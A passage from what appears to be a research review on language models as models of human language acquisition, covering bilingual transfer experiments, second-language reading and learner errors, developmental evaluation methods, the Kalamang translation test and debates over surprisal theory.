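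The bilingual models scored almost as well on grammar as models trained on twice as much text in the second language. They scored 71.5% on Chinese grammar, compared with 71.8% for models trained on 100 million words of Chinese, and 78.8% on Dutch grammar, compared with 80.2%. It made no clear difference whether each parent spoke only one language or both parents mixed them.

To find out whether the other language affected English at all, the researchers replaced the Spanish half with noise.

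| Training text | English grammar | Similarity of English words (correlation with people) | Spanish grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only (50 million words) | 75.4% | 0.55 | 65.4% |
| English and Spanish | 74.5% | 0.55 | 78.2% |
| English and Spanish with the words shuffled | 75.0% | 0.55 | 66.9% |
| English and random characters | 73.9% | 0.44 | 65.6% |

The English-only models scored above 50% in Spanish because some answers can be guessed from sentence length. The differences in English grammar scores were within the variation between training runs. Models trained on real Spanish did no better on English grammar than those trained on shuffled Spanish, so the experiment found no positive transfer either. The 50 million words of English may have left little for Spanish to add. Positive and negative transfer may also have cancelled out in the averages.

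Given this result, two languages are unlikely to confuse a learner merely because their statistics differ. Children may still face other difficulties, since they must also divide their time and attention between languages.

With less text, a second language sometimes appears to help a great deal, but the largest gain in one study reflects a model's failure in French more than the benefit of English. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* trained models on 2.5 million tokens of speech to children, either all in French or split equally between French and English. It then trained them further to judge whether one French sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of a small model called BabyBERTa rose from 28% with French alone to 55% with both languages. But guessing yields 33%, so the French-only model had not learned the task. RoBERTa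 scored 64% with French alone, and replacing half the French with English lowered this to 60%.

### Letters, sounds and tokens

Some apparent transfer comes from how a tokeniser splits text. The word "pain" means "bread" in French, and a bilingual tokeniser may give it the same token in both languages. A model trained on French before English then starts English with a representation of "pain" learned from sentences about bread. A French speaker reading the English word may also think of bread, but the two words sound different, so a listener is much less likely to confuse them.

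In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, random characters lowered the score for English word similarity from 0.55 to 0.44. With the tokeniser from the English and Spanish models, the score was 0.53. Most of the drop therefore came from the tokeniser, which had broken English words into smaller pieces to make room for the random characters.

In *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs*, Theodoropoulos, Lymperaiou and Filandrianos (2026) reduced the role of spelling by converting text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. They trained each model first on one of four languages and then on that language and English together, with 10 million words of each. The table compares models trained on phonemes with those trained on ordinary spelling. The simple test covers six basic points of English grammar.

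| First language | Grammar compared with English | BLiMP, spelling | BLiMP, phonemes | Simple test, spelling | Simple test, phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Similar | 66.2% | 62.6% | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Swedish | Similar | 65.4% | 62.6% | 83.5% | 74.9% |
| Persian | Different | 65.2% | 60.9% | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| Basque | Different | 63.2% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 70.7% |

When trained on spelling, the Persian models did about as well as the Swedish ones, although Persian grammar is less like English. When trained on phonemes, the models for both Germanic languages did better than those for Persian and Basque. Theodoropoulos and colleagues conclude that the first language matters more when models learn from sounds. On BLiMP, however, the gap between the best and worst first language was smaller with phonemes (1.8 points) than with spelling (3.0). The results show more clearly that, with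 phonemes, models did better when the grammar of their first language was closer to English.

The cause is less certain, because the two versions differed in more than sound and spelling. The phoneme models processed one sound at a time, while the spelling models processed longer pieces of words. The researchers say that models trained on single letters would be a better match for the phoneme models. They also chose only one language for each combination of grammar and sounds, each either similar or different, so any other peculiarity of Persian or Basque could have affected the results.

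### Keeping the first language

The models differ most from people in how easily they lose their first language. Constantinescu and colleagues' models lost theirs almost completely when they stopped receiving it, but kept it when they continued to receive both languages. Oba and colleagues' models also continued to receive both, and lost much less of their first language. Those that learned French first ended just below 70% on a test of French grammar, while models that continued with French alone generally stayed above 70%.

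This small loss resembles one in people, whose first language can suffer when they use a second one heavily. Issam and colleagues kept the first language in the training text to prevent forgetting. Their models can therefore show how two languages affect each other when training continues in both, but not why an adult emigrant keeps a first language with little practice.

### Reading in a second language

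People tend to look longer at words they find hard to predict, so a language model's surprisal helps to predict reading times. A model trained only on English may predict non-native readers' times poorly, because their expectations also come from another language. For example, according to *Predicting Native Language from Gaze* (2017), Japanese and Chinese speakers spend less time on English words such as "the", which their own languages lack.

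Aoyama and Schneider found that surprisal from their second-language models helped predict non-native reading times. They evaluated each model separately, but did not test whether adding one model's surprisal to another's improved the predictions. Issam, Winther and Frank (2026), in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, tested this for 11 first languages, using eye movements that other researchers had recorded while people read 12 English texts.

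For each group of readers, they combined surprisal from a matching model, such as a Turkish-English model for Turkish readers, with surprisal from a model with another first language. They then tested whether each significantly improved the predictions when added to the other. The table shows how often it did.

| Measure | Matching model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the word | 17% | 23% |
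| All looks before the eyes first leave the word | 55% | 30% |
| Time until the eyes move past the word, including rereading | 54% | 31% |
| All looks at the word | 77% | 64% |

Matching the first language helped with every measure except the first look, which mostly reflects recognising the word. The later measures also reflect how readers fit a word into the sentence, and grammar from their first language could make this harder. For native English readers, surprisal from the bilingual models had little or no advantage over surprisal from English-only models.

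The effect of readers' proficiency fits human transfer well. For the two latest measures, a bilingual model's advantage over an English-only one was largest for readers who scored between about 65% and 80% on an English vocabulary test, and close to zero for those who scored above 90%. Issam and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because beginners rely mainly on how common a word is, while advanced readers rely less on their first language.

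The advantage of a matching model also depended on script. In the measure that covers all looks at a word before the eyes first leave it, a matching model had an advantage only for first languages written in the Latin alphabet. For other scripts, an advantage appeared only in the later measures. The researchers suggest that familiar letters can activate words in both languages at once, whereas the first language influences readers of another script only when they process sound or meaning. This is plausible for people, but the Latin-alphabet models could also share tokens between their two languages, which may also explain the result.

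The improvements in prediction were tiny, on the order of ten-thousandths in the measure of fit. Models with a first language different from the reader's often improved prediction too, so much of what bilingual surprisal contributes is not specific to the reader's first language. The experiment is still some of the best evidence for human-like transfer, because it tests the models against second-language readers with different first languages.

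### Producing learner errors

A model can score the correct sentence in a pair higher and still write "I went to library". *Dango* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what a Japanese-trained model writes in English. The model has 1.8 billion weights, many times more than the other models in this section.

Web text labeled as Japanese can contain English, including whole translated documents, so the researchers first had to filter the English out. A model trained on the unfiltered text scored 92% on a test of English grammar before the second stage, in which it would be trained on English. After the researchers removed documents and lines with long stretches of English, a new model scored about 65%. Oba and colleagues and Aoyama and Schneider also trained on web text, so some of their models may have learned a little English before the second stage.

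Matta and colleagues then trained the filtered model on about 9,000 short English lessons, which GPT-5.2 had written with explanations in Japanese. After training on all but the most advanced lessons, the model translated Japanese sentences into English. Another language model labeled each use of seven features in the translations, including verb tense and agreement, as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared the pattern of errors with that in essays by real learners. In the table, 0 would mean that the model's errors and the learners' errors were distributed across the seven features in exactly the same way.

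| Model | Difference from Japanese learners' errors |
|---|---|
| Japanese first, filtered text | 0.011 |
| Japanese first, unfiltered text | 0.030 |
| Japanese and English together from the start | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.5, told to write like a Japanese learner | 0.019 |

The filtered model had the most human-like distribution of errors. Its errors were slightly closer to those of Korean learners (0.009) than to those of Japanese learners, which Matta and colleagues attribute to the similarity of Korean and Japanese. This explanation fits less well with a second measure, which also accounts for how often learners make errors. By that measure, the model was closer to both Korean and Thai learners than to Japanese learners, even though Thai is very unlike Japanese.

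The seven features also did not include articles, the best-known difficulty for Japanese learners. The researchers found article errors in individual translations but did not count them. The model was also translating, while the learners were writing essays on set topics. The distribution of errors suggests transfer from Japanese, but counting missing articles in comparable texts would test this more directly.

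### Data on second-language learners

The learners' essays came from ICNALE, a collection of English writing and speech by learners with various first languages. Such corpora contain real errors, but they can miss the constructions learners find hardest, because a learner who is unsure about relative clauses, for example, can avoid them and so make no mistakes with them. Researchers therefore also have to count how often learners use each construction.

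Reading data avoid this problem because everyone reads the same text. MECO L2, the collection that Issam and colleagues used, covers readers with 13 first languages. Another collection, CELER, has 365 participants, some of them native speakers. But it can be hard to tell whether a slow reader is struggling with the grammar, an unfamiliar word or the alphabet. Most of these readers also took part only once, so the data don't show how their reading changed as they learned.

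Grammaticality judgements are the human data most directly comparable to a model's results on minimal pairs. The online quiz by Hartshorne and colleagues collected them from hundreds of thousands of people, but it recorded each person's knowledge at only one point in time. A model trained on Japanese and then English can be given a BLiMP score, but researchers have no scores from Japanese speakers learning English on the same sentences to compare it with.

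There is also no equivalent of Wordbank for second-language learners. Children of the same age have had roughly similar amounts of time to learn, and parents can mark the same checklist month after month. Second-language learners start at different ages and know different first languages, and their exposure ranges from two lessons a week to full workdays in the language. A study that compared 12 first languages, four starting ages and three levels of proficiency would have 144 groups. Even if all 365 people in CELER were learners, each group would average two or three people.

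## Using developmental evidence to evaluate language models

Researchers can test a language model to find out how well it represents a human learner, how efficiently it learns, or what it can do. These questions are separate. A model that learned words in the same order as children could help researchers understand how children learn, even if it wrote badly. Learning words in a different order from children, such as "giraffe" before "ball", does not make a chatbot worse at translation.

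| Question | Evidence | Role of data on human learners |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model represent a human learner? | Similar order, speed and errors | Essential |
| How efficiently does it learn? | Performance for a given amount of text | Sets a target |
| What can it do? | Performance after training | Helps researchers design the tests |

The BabyLM Challenge combines all three kinds of evidence into one average, so readers cannot answer any of these questions directly from a model's rank.

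### From similar curves to similar learning

The case for using children's development to judge a model of human learning has four premises:

1. Researchers know how children's abilities develop.
2. They can match points in a model's training with children's ages.
3. If a model and children develop similarly, they learn in similar ways.
4. The resulting score separates good models of children from bad ones.

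The first premise holds best for vocabulary. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) explains that the evidence for most other abilities comes mainly from laboratory studies of infants at different ages. Even a well-documented trajectory is usually an average, which may not match any individual child's development. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should try to explain differences between people instead of averaging them away. A developmental test could check, for example, whether models trained on different families' speech differ in the same ways as those families' children.

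The second premise is shakier. Yang and colleagues list three estimates of how many words children have heard by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. The widest range equals 1.2 to 12 million words a year, so a model trained on 10 million words could correspond to a child of 10 months or one of more than 8 years. Repetition makes the match even less certain. After ten passes through 10 million words, a model has processed 100 million words, but 90 million of them were repeats.

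Comparing the order of learning avoids most of this problem, because researchers only need to know what came first. Comparing speed requires more assumptions. For instance, Frank's finding that word learning accelerates in children but not in language models depends on the assumption that children hear about the same amount of speech each month.

The third premise is the weakest. Shah and colleagues point out that similar learning curves show only a correlation, and that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model and a child may learn structures in the same order only because both learn frequent ones first.

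Better evidence would come from changing a model's training and checking whether its development changes as a theory predicts. Charles Yang's account of dropped subjects predicts that children stop dropping them sooner if they hear more sentences like "There is a toy on the floor". Researchers could double the number of such sentences in a model's training text and see whether it stops accepting "Tickles me" earlier in training. A match would not prove that children learn this way, but it would be harder to explain as a coincidence.

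Comparing language models with children requires a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human behaviour. Chang and Bergen, for example, match the point at which a word's surprisal has fallen halfway to the point at which half of children say the word. Shah and colleagues recommend trying several linking hypotheses, because a similarity found under one may not appear under another.

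The BabyLM score for age of acquisition did not satisfy the fourth premise, because a failed training run scored far higher than working models. A better-designed score might satisfy it, but researchers would have to show that it does.

### What a developmental score needs

Testing an untrained network shows how many points a model can get from the scoring method alone, and testing a model from a failed training run shows whether damage can raise the score. Researchers could cause such failures deliberately, for example by setting the learning rate too high, and reject any measure on which the model's score does not fall.

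A second baseline should use only word frequency. In Chang and Bergen's English data, frequency explained about 1% of the variation in when children learn words, a correlation of about 0.1. For Portillo López's Spanish nouns, the correlation was 0.59 in absolute value. A model with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore do much better than word frequency on the English list but worse on the Spanish list. For tests of grammar, the equivalent baseline is a program that predicts each word from the few before it.

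Researchers should also train each model several times with different random starting weights, or seeds, because a single run can give a misleading score on some tests. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, one run of the best training method scored 34.0 on the test of endings for invented adjectives, while the average of three runs was 14.3. The two figures were much closer on BLiMP, at 71.4 and 71.3.

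The human data also limit how high a score can go. Suppose researchers divide the children at random into two groups, calculate each word's age of acquisition in both, and find that the two sets of ages correlate at 0.8. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the combined data:

reliability = 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

If the reliability of the children's average scores is 0.89, even a perfect model of the average child would correlate with them at only about √0.89 = 0.94, because the rest of the variation is noise. If the two groups of children correlated at only 0.2, the reliability would be 0.33 and the ceiling 0.58. A model that scored 0.5 would be close to the ceiling in the second case but not in the first.

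Researchers should say how they converted a model's amount of training into a child's age, including how many words a year they assumed and whether they counted repeated text. They can then repeat the analysis with a low and a high estimate of children's input, because a conclusion that holds for only one estimate is weak.

A model is less likely to match human results by chance when it is tested on several abilities. For this purpose, María Andrea Cruz Blandón and colleagues designed MetaEval, a framework that compares a model's development with infants' laboratory results on many abilities. Portillo López likewise recommends testing models against several groups of people instead of giving each model a single verdict.

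### Measuring how efficiently a model learns

Efficiency is easier to measure because a model can learn efficiently without resembling a child. The simplest method is to plot the model's loss (its average surprisal) against the amount of training text and calculate the area under the curve. If two models finish with the same loss, the one with the smaller area learned to predict well sooner.

A related measure, prequential code length, comes from data compression. The model predicts each new word before learning from it, and researchers add up the surprisals:

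code length = Σ −log₂ pₜ(wₜ)

Here pₜ(wₜ) is the probability the model gives to word wₜ after training only on the words before it. The total is the number of bits needed to send the text to someone who trains an identical model on the words as they arrive. If the model goes through the text once, the total is also the area under its curve for new words.

Veitsman and colleagues, who trained models on music and other patterns before human language, used two measures to compare them with a baseline trained on language alone. One is the loss ratio:

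ρ = (area under the model's loss curve / area under the baseline's loss curve) − 1

They measured loss on text kept out of training and ignored the first 2 million tokens, where large differences could dominate the result. The other measure is token efficiency:

τ = (tokens in the earlier stage + language tokens needed to match the baseline's final loss) / tokens used by the baseline

Lower values are better for both. Suppose models A and B each train once on the same 100 million words. The table gives their average surprisal, in bits per word, for each new block of text.

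| Block of text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 million words | 8 | 10 |
| Second 20 million | 6 | 9 |
| Third 20 million | 6 | 8 |
| Fourth 20 million | 6 | 7 |
| Last 20 million | 6 | 6 |
| Code length | 640 million bits | 800 million bits |

The two models would predict equally well if tested at the end. But A's code length is 20% shorter, so its loss ratio relative to B is −0.2 if we count from the first word. A reaches 6 bits by the end of the second block, after 40 million words, so its token efficiency is 40%.

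Now suppose A had first trained on 20 million tokens of piano music, and count each word as one token. Its token efficiency would be (20 + 40)/100 = 60%, but its loss ratio would still be −0.2, because it leaves out the piano training. A researcher who reported only the loss ratio could hide a large amount of extra training.

Loss per token is comparable only between models that split text in the same way. A model that splits "playing" into "play" and "ing" makes two predictions where a model that keeps the word whole makes one. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing each model's total surprisal on a text by the number of characters in it.

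A lower loss also does not guarantee better grammar, as the models trained first on music showed. Researchers can measure how efficiently a model learns grammar by plotting its accuracy on minimal pairs instead of its loss.

Accuracy does not always keep rising during training. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model that passed 60% on a supplementary set of minimal pairs after about 7 million tokens and then got worse. If researchers recorded only how soon it reached 60%, they would miss the later decline. They should therefore report the whole accuracy curve along with the final score.

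### When the task hides what a model knows

Developmental psychologists have long studied learners who cannot explain what they know. In a 2023 commentary, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Michael Frank recommended using their methods to test language models. These methods include testing with invented words, as Berko did, and adding control questions that detect shortcuts, such as making a verb agree with the nearest noun.

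Psychologists also try to reduce task demands, the parts of a test that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand. Reducing task demands does not mean removing difficulty that is part of the ability itself. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make a sum harder but still test arithmetic, while putting the same sum into a complicated story also tests reading.

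Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands affect weaker models more. They used 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar directly, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences in a minimal pair. In the more demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer "1" or "2". They made a similar comparison for word prediction, and for two kinds of reasoning they compared choosing an answer with producing one.

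For most of the tests, they measured the difference between the two versions in log odds. Suppose a small model gets 80% right in the direct test and 50% when asked. Its odds of being right are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the gap is ln(4/1) = 1.39. If a larger model gets 95% and 90%, the gap is only ln(19/9) = 0.75, so the demanding version understates the small model's ability more.

Larger models had smaller gaps in grammar, word prediction and reasoning by analogy. The trend was similar but not statistically significant for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family, however, the gaps changed little with size. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the Pythia models were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the others.

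Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights. Its direct word predictions soon stopped improving much, but it kept getting better at answering a question about which word came next. A researcher who only asked the model questions would conclude that it learned to predict words much later than it did.

The order in which children's abilities appear may reflect the demands of the tests. If researchers test one point of grammar with pictures and another by asking children to produce a sentence, the second may seem to develop later even if children learn both at the same time. To compare the order in children with the order in models, researchers need to test both groups consistently across abilities.

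The direct test, which checks whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, is not always the right one. Someone who wants to use a chatbot to correct essays also needs it to understand and answer questions about grammar.

### Checkpoints from large models

Most companies release only the finished versions of their large models, if they release the weights at all. Outsiders can therefore test what a model can do but can't track how it learned. Many commercial services also withhold the word probabilities needed to calculate surprisal, which is why Hu and Frank used only openly available models.

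Pythia and OLMo are exceptions, since their developers published checkpoints and training text. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, and 21 from the first stage of training OLMo 3. Step 0 is the untrained network, which gives researchers one of the necessary baselines without extra work.

The early Pythia checkpoints also fall within the range of a child's input. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, so step 64 comes after about 134 million tokens, or roughly 100 million words. The study includes seven trained checkpoints up to that point. Its first OLMo 2 checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps and about 4 billion tokens, which is about thirty times the upper estimate of a child's input.

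A Pythia model at step 64 is not equivalent to a BabyLM model trained on 100 million words. Pythia's training schedule spans about 300 billion tokens and raises the learning rate gradually over roughly the first 1,400 steps, so at step 64 the model is still making very small adjustments and has learned little. Published checkpoints are therefore more useful for studying the order in which large models learn than for comparing their efficiency with children's.

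### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Researchers can also test how well a trained model learns something new. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2024) asked a model to translate Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia with almost no presence on the web, after putting a grammar book and other materials into its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) reports that these materials include a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. The model's weights did not change, so it had to learn from the prompt.

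The researchers scored translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) raised several problems with this comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and the person may have learned from the test itself. The original study also did not separate the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences.

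They therefore split the book in two and gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows its scores on chrF++, a version of the measure that also counts matching words and pairs of words.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Examples and word translations only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
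| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |

Most of the book's benefit came from its examples, although they made up less than a fifth of the text. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English, but it raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to vocabulary, because the whole book contains more of the test's words than the examples alone do. Across all their prompts, the share of test words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. The whole book's advantage in translation into Kalamang also shrank to 0.7 points when they arranged the examples more clearly, with a translation of each part of each word.

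The explanations still helped, possibly because they also contain Kalamang words. Gemini could also use some grammatical information. When tested on distinguishing real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged, it did best with the examples and a standardised description of grammatical features, such as usual word order.

Aycock and colleagues suggest that people may differ from models here, because people usually learn to solve problems better from examples with explanations than from examples alone. To test this for Kalamang, researchers would have to give people the same parts of the book.

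Later studies have had different results on how useful grammatical explanations are. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, describe one study in which rules helped after researchers rewrote them as computer-like instructions, and another, on Manchu, in which adding grammar to a dictionary helped little.

Šnajdr and colleagues tried to teach a model with 4 billion parameters the general skill of translating with the help of dictionary entries, example sentences and passages from grammar books. They gave it higher rewards for translations with higher chrF scores, then tested it on Kalamang, which they had left out of the training. Its score from English into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Across five unfamiliar languages, the average rose from 18 to 27, while training the model to imitate correct translations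 lowered it to 9. Imitation worked better for languages included in the training, so the model trained that way had learned those languages rather than how to learn a new one.

Newer models have made little progress at translating Kalamang without reference materials. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, tested translation from Kalamang into English with 500 sentences from the grammar book. GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on chrF++ without help, compared with 11.3 for the older GPT-4.1. These scores are near the practical minimum, because even unrelated English sentences share some letters and words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 without help and 27.8 with relevant sections of the book. The same kind of help added only about one point for two other languages, Tuatschin and Mandan.

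These scores are not comparable with those of Aycock and colleagues, because the test sentences differ. The scores may also underestimate today's best models, which are newer than GPT-5.2. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) states that leading models still cannot translate Kalamang unaided, but it cites only the 2024 study as evidence. The grammar book is freely available online, so future models could learn Kalamang in training. The test would then no longer measure learning from the prompt.

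The Kalamang test measures what a model can do with a reference book. This is closer to an adult studying a foreign language than to a child acquiring a first one, because a child has no English translations to learn from. The test shows that a large model can learn part of a language from far less text than it needed for English, but the model starts with everything it learned from English and other languages.

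### Does a model need a justification in advance?

Some researchers object to the way their colleagues choose models in the first place. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes the argument about reading. Surprisal theory holds that words are harder to process when they are less predictable:

difficulty = a × surprisal + b

Here a is a positive constant and b depends only on the preceding words. Cotterell, also a BabyLM organiser, proves that under mild conditions, for any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model that fits it.

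Suppose only three words can follow "She walked the", and their difficulty for readers is 1 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 3 for "bus". We can build a language model by making each word's probability proportional to e^(−difficulty), which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The surprisals are then 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats, so each extra point of difficulty adds exactly one nat. If readers had found "bus" easiest and "dog" hardest, we could have built another model that fitted equally well. The theory that difficulty rises with surprisal therefore makes a testable prediction only if researchers choose the model for reasons other than its fit to the reading data.

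For years, many researchers assumed that the right model was the one that best predicted ordinary text. This made the theory testable, because models that predicted text better should also have predicted reading times better. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that this holds only up to a point, after which larger models predict text better but reading times worse. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reply that the middle layers of larger models still match human reading well. Cotterell answers that the original assumption still fails, because it was about how well the whole model predicts text.

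Cotterell sees two difficulties with training models on text like the language children hear. The resemblance gives researchers a reason for choosing that text, but with so little of it, what a model learns depends heavily on its design, starting weights and training method, which need their own justification. The tests also compare models with adult readers, so researchers would have to explain why adults' expectations should reflect what they heard as children.

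The first difficulty also affects comparisons with children's own development, but the second does not. Researchers can vary a model's design, training text and scoring rule until its learning order resembles children's. An award for the most human-like model encourages this. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) proposes deciding which designs are plausible models of the mind before comparing them with human data, instead of picking whichever fits best.

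One reply is that real models are less flexible than the mathematical argument suggests. Cotterell himself cites an experiment by Ryo Yoshida and colleagues, who trained language models directly on reading times. The models learned to reproduce the difficulty of sentences that mislead readers, but even with this training they did not reproduce some effects of limited memory. Ficarra and colleagues tried nine measures and three collections of text without finding a good match to the order in which children learn words. A match would therefore not be trivial, though it would become less impressive with each additional model researchers tried.

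Another reply is that scientists never test a theory by itself. Newton's second law, F = ma, is also impossible to refute if we can invent any force we like. It became testable in combination with separate laws, such as the law of gravity. Cotterell accepts this but argues that language models also need such separate laws to be testable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers inferred the position of an unknown planet and then found Neptune, but adjusting a language model until it fits the existing data predicts nothing new.

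Some researchers have already built models with an independent justification. William Timkey and Tal Linzen drew on theories of human working memory to limit a network's ability to look back at earlier words. The network reproduced some of the confusion that people experience when a sentence contains several similar nouns. Michael Hahn and colleagues combined GPT-2 with a model of imperfect memory, derived predictions about nested sentences and confirmed them in three experiments. The justification for this combined model is only partial, because it covers the memory component but not GPT-2.

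Shah and colleagues emphasize comparing several designs over justifying one in advance. If a model with limited memory matches people and an otherwise identical model without the limit does not, that is evidence that the limit matters, even if the rest of the design is unlike a brain. Researchers could apply both ideas to language acquisition by first fixing the designs, training text and scoring rule, then testing the models against data from children whose age or language played no part in those choices.
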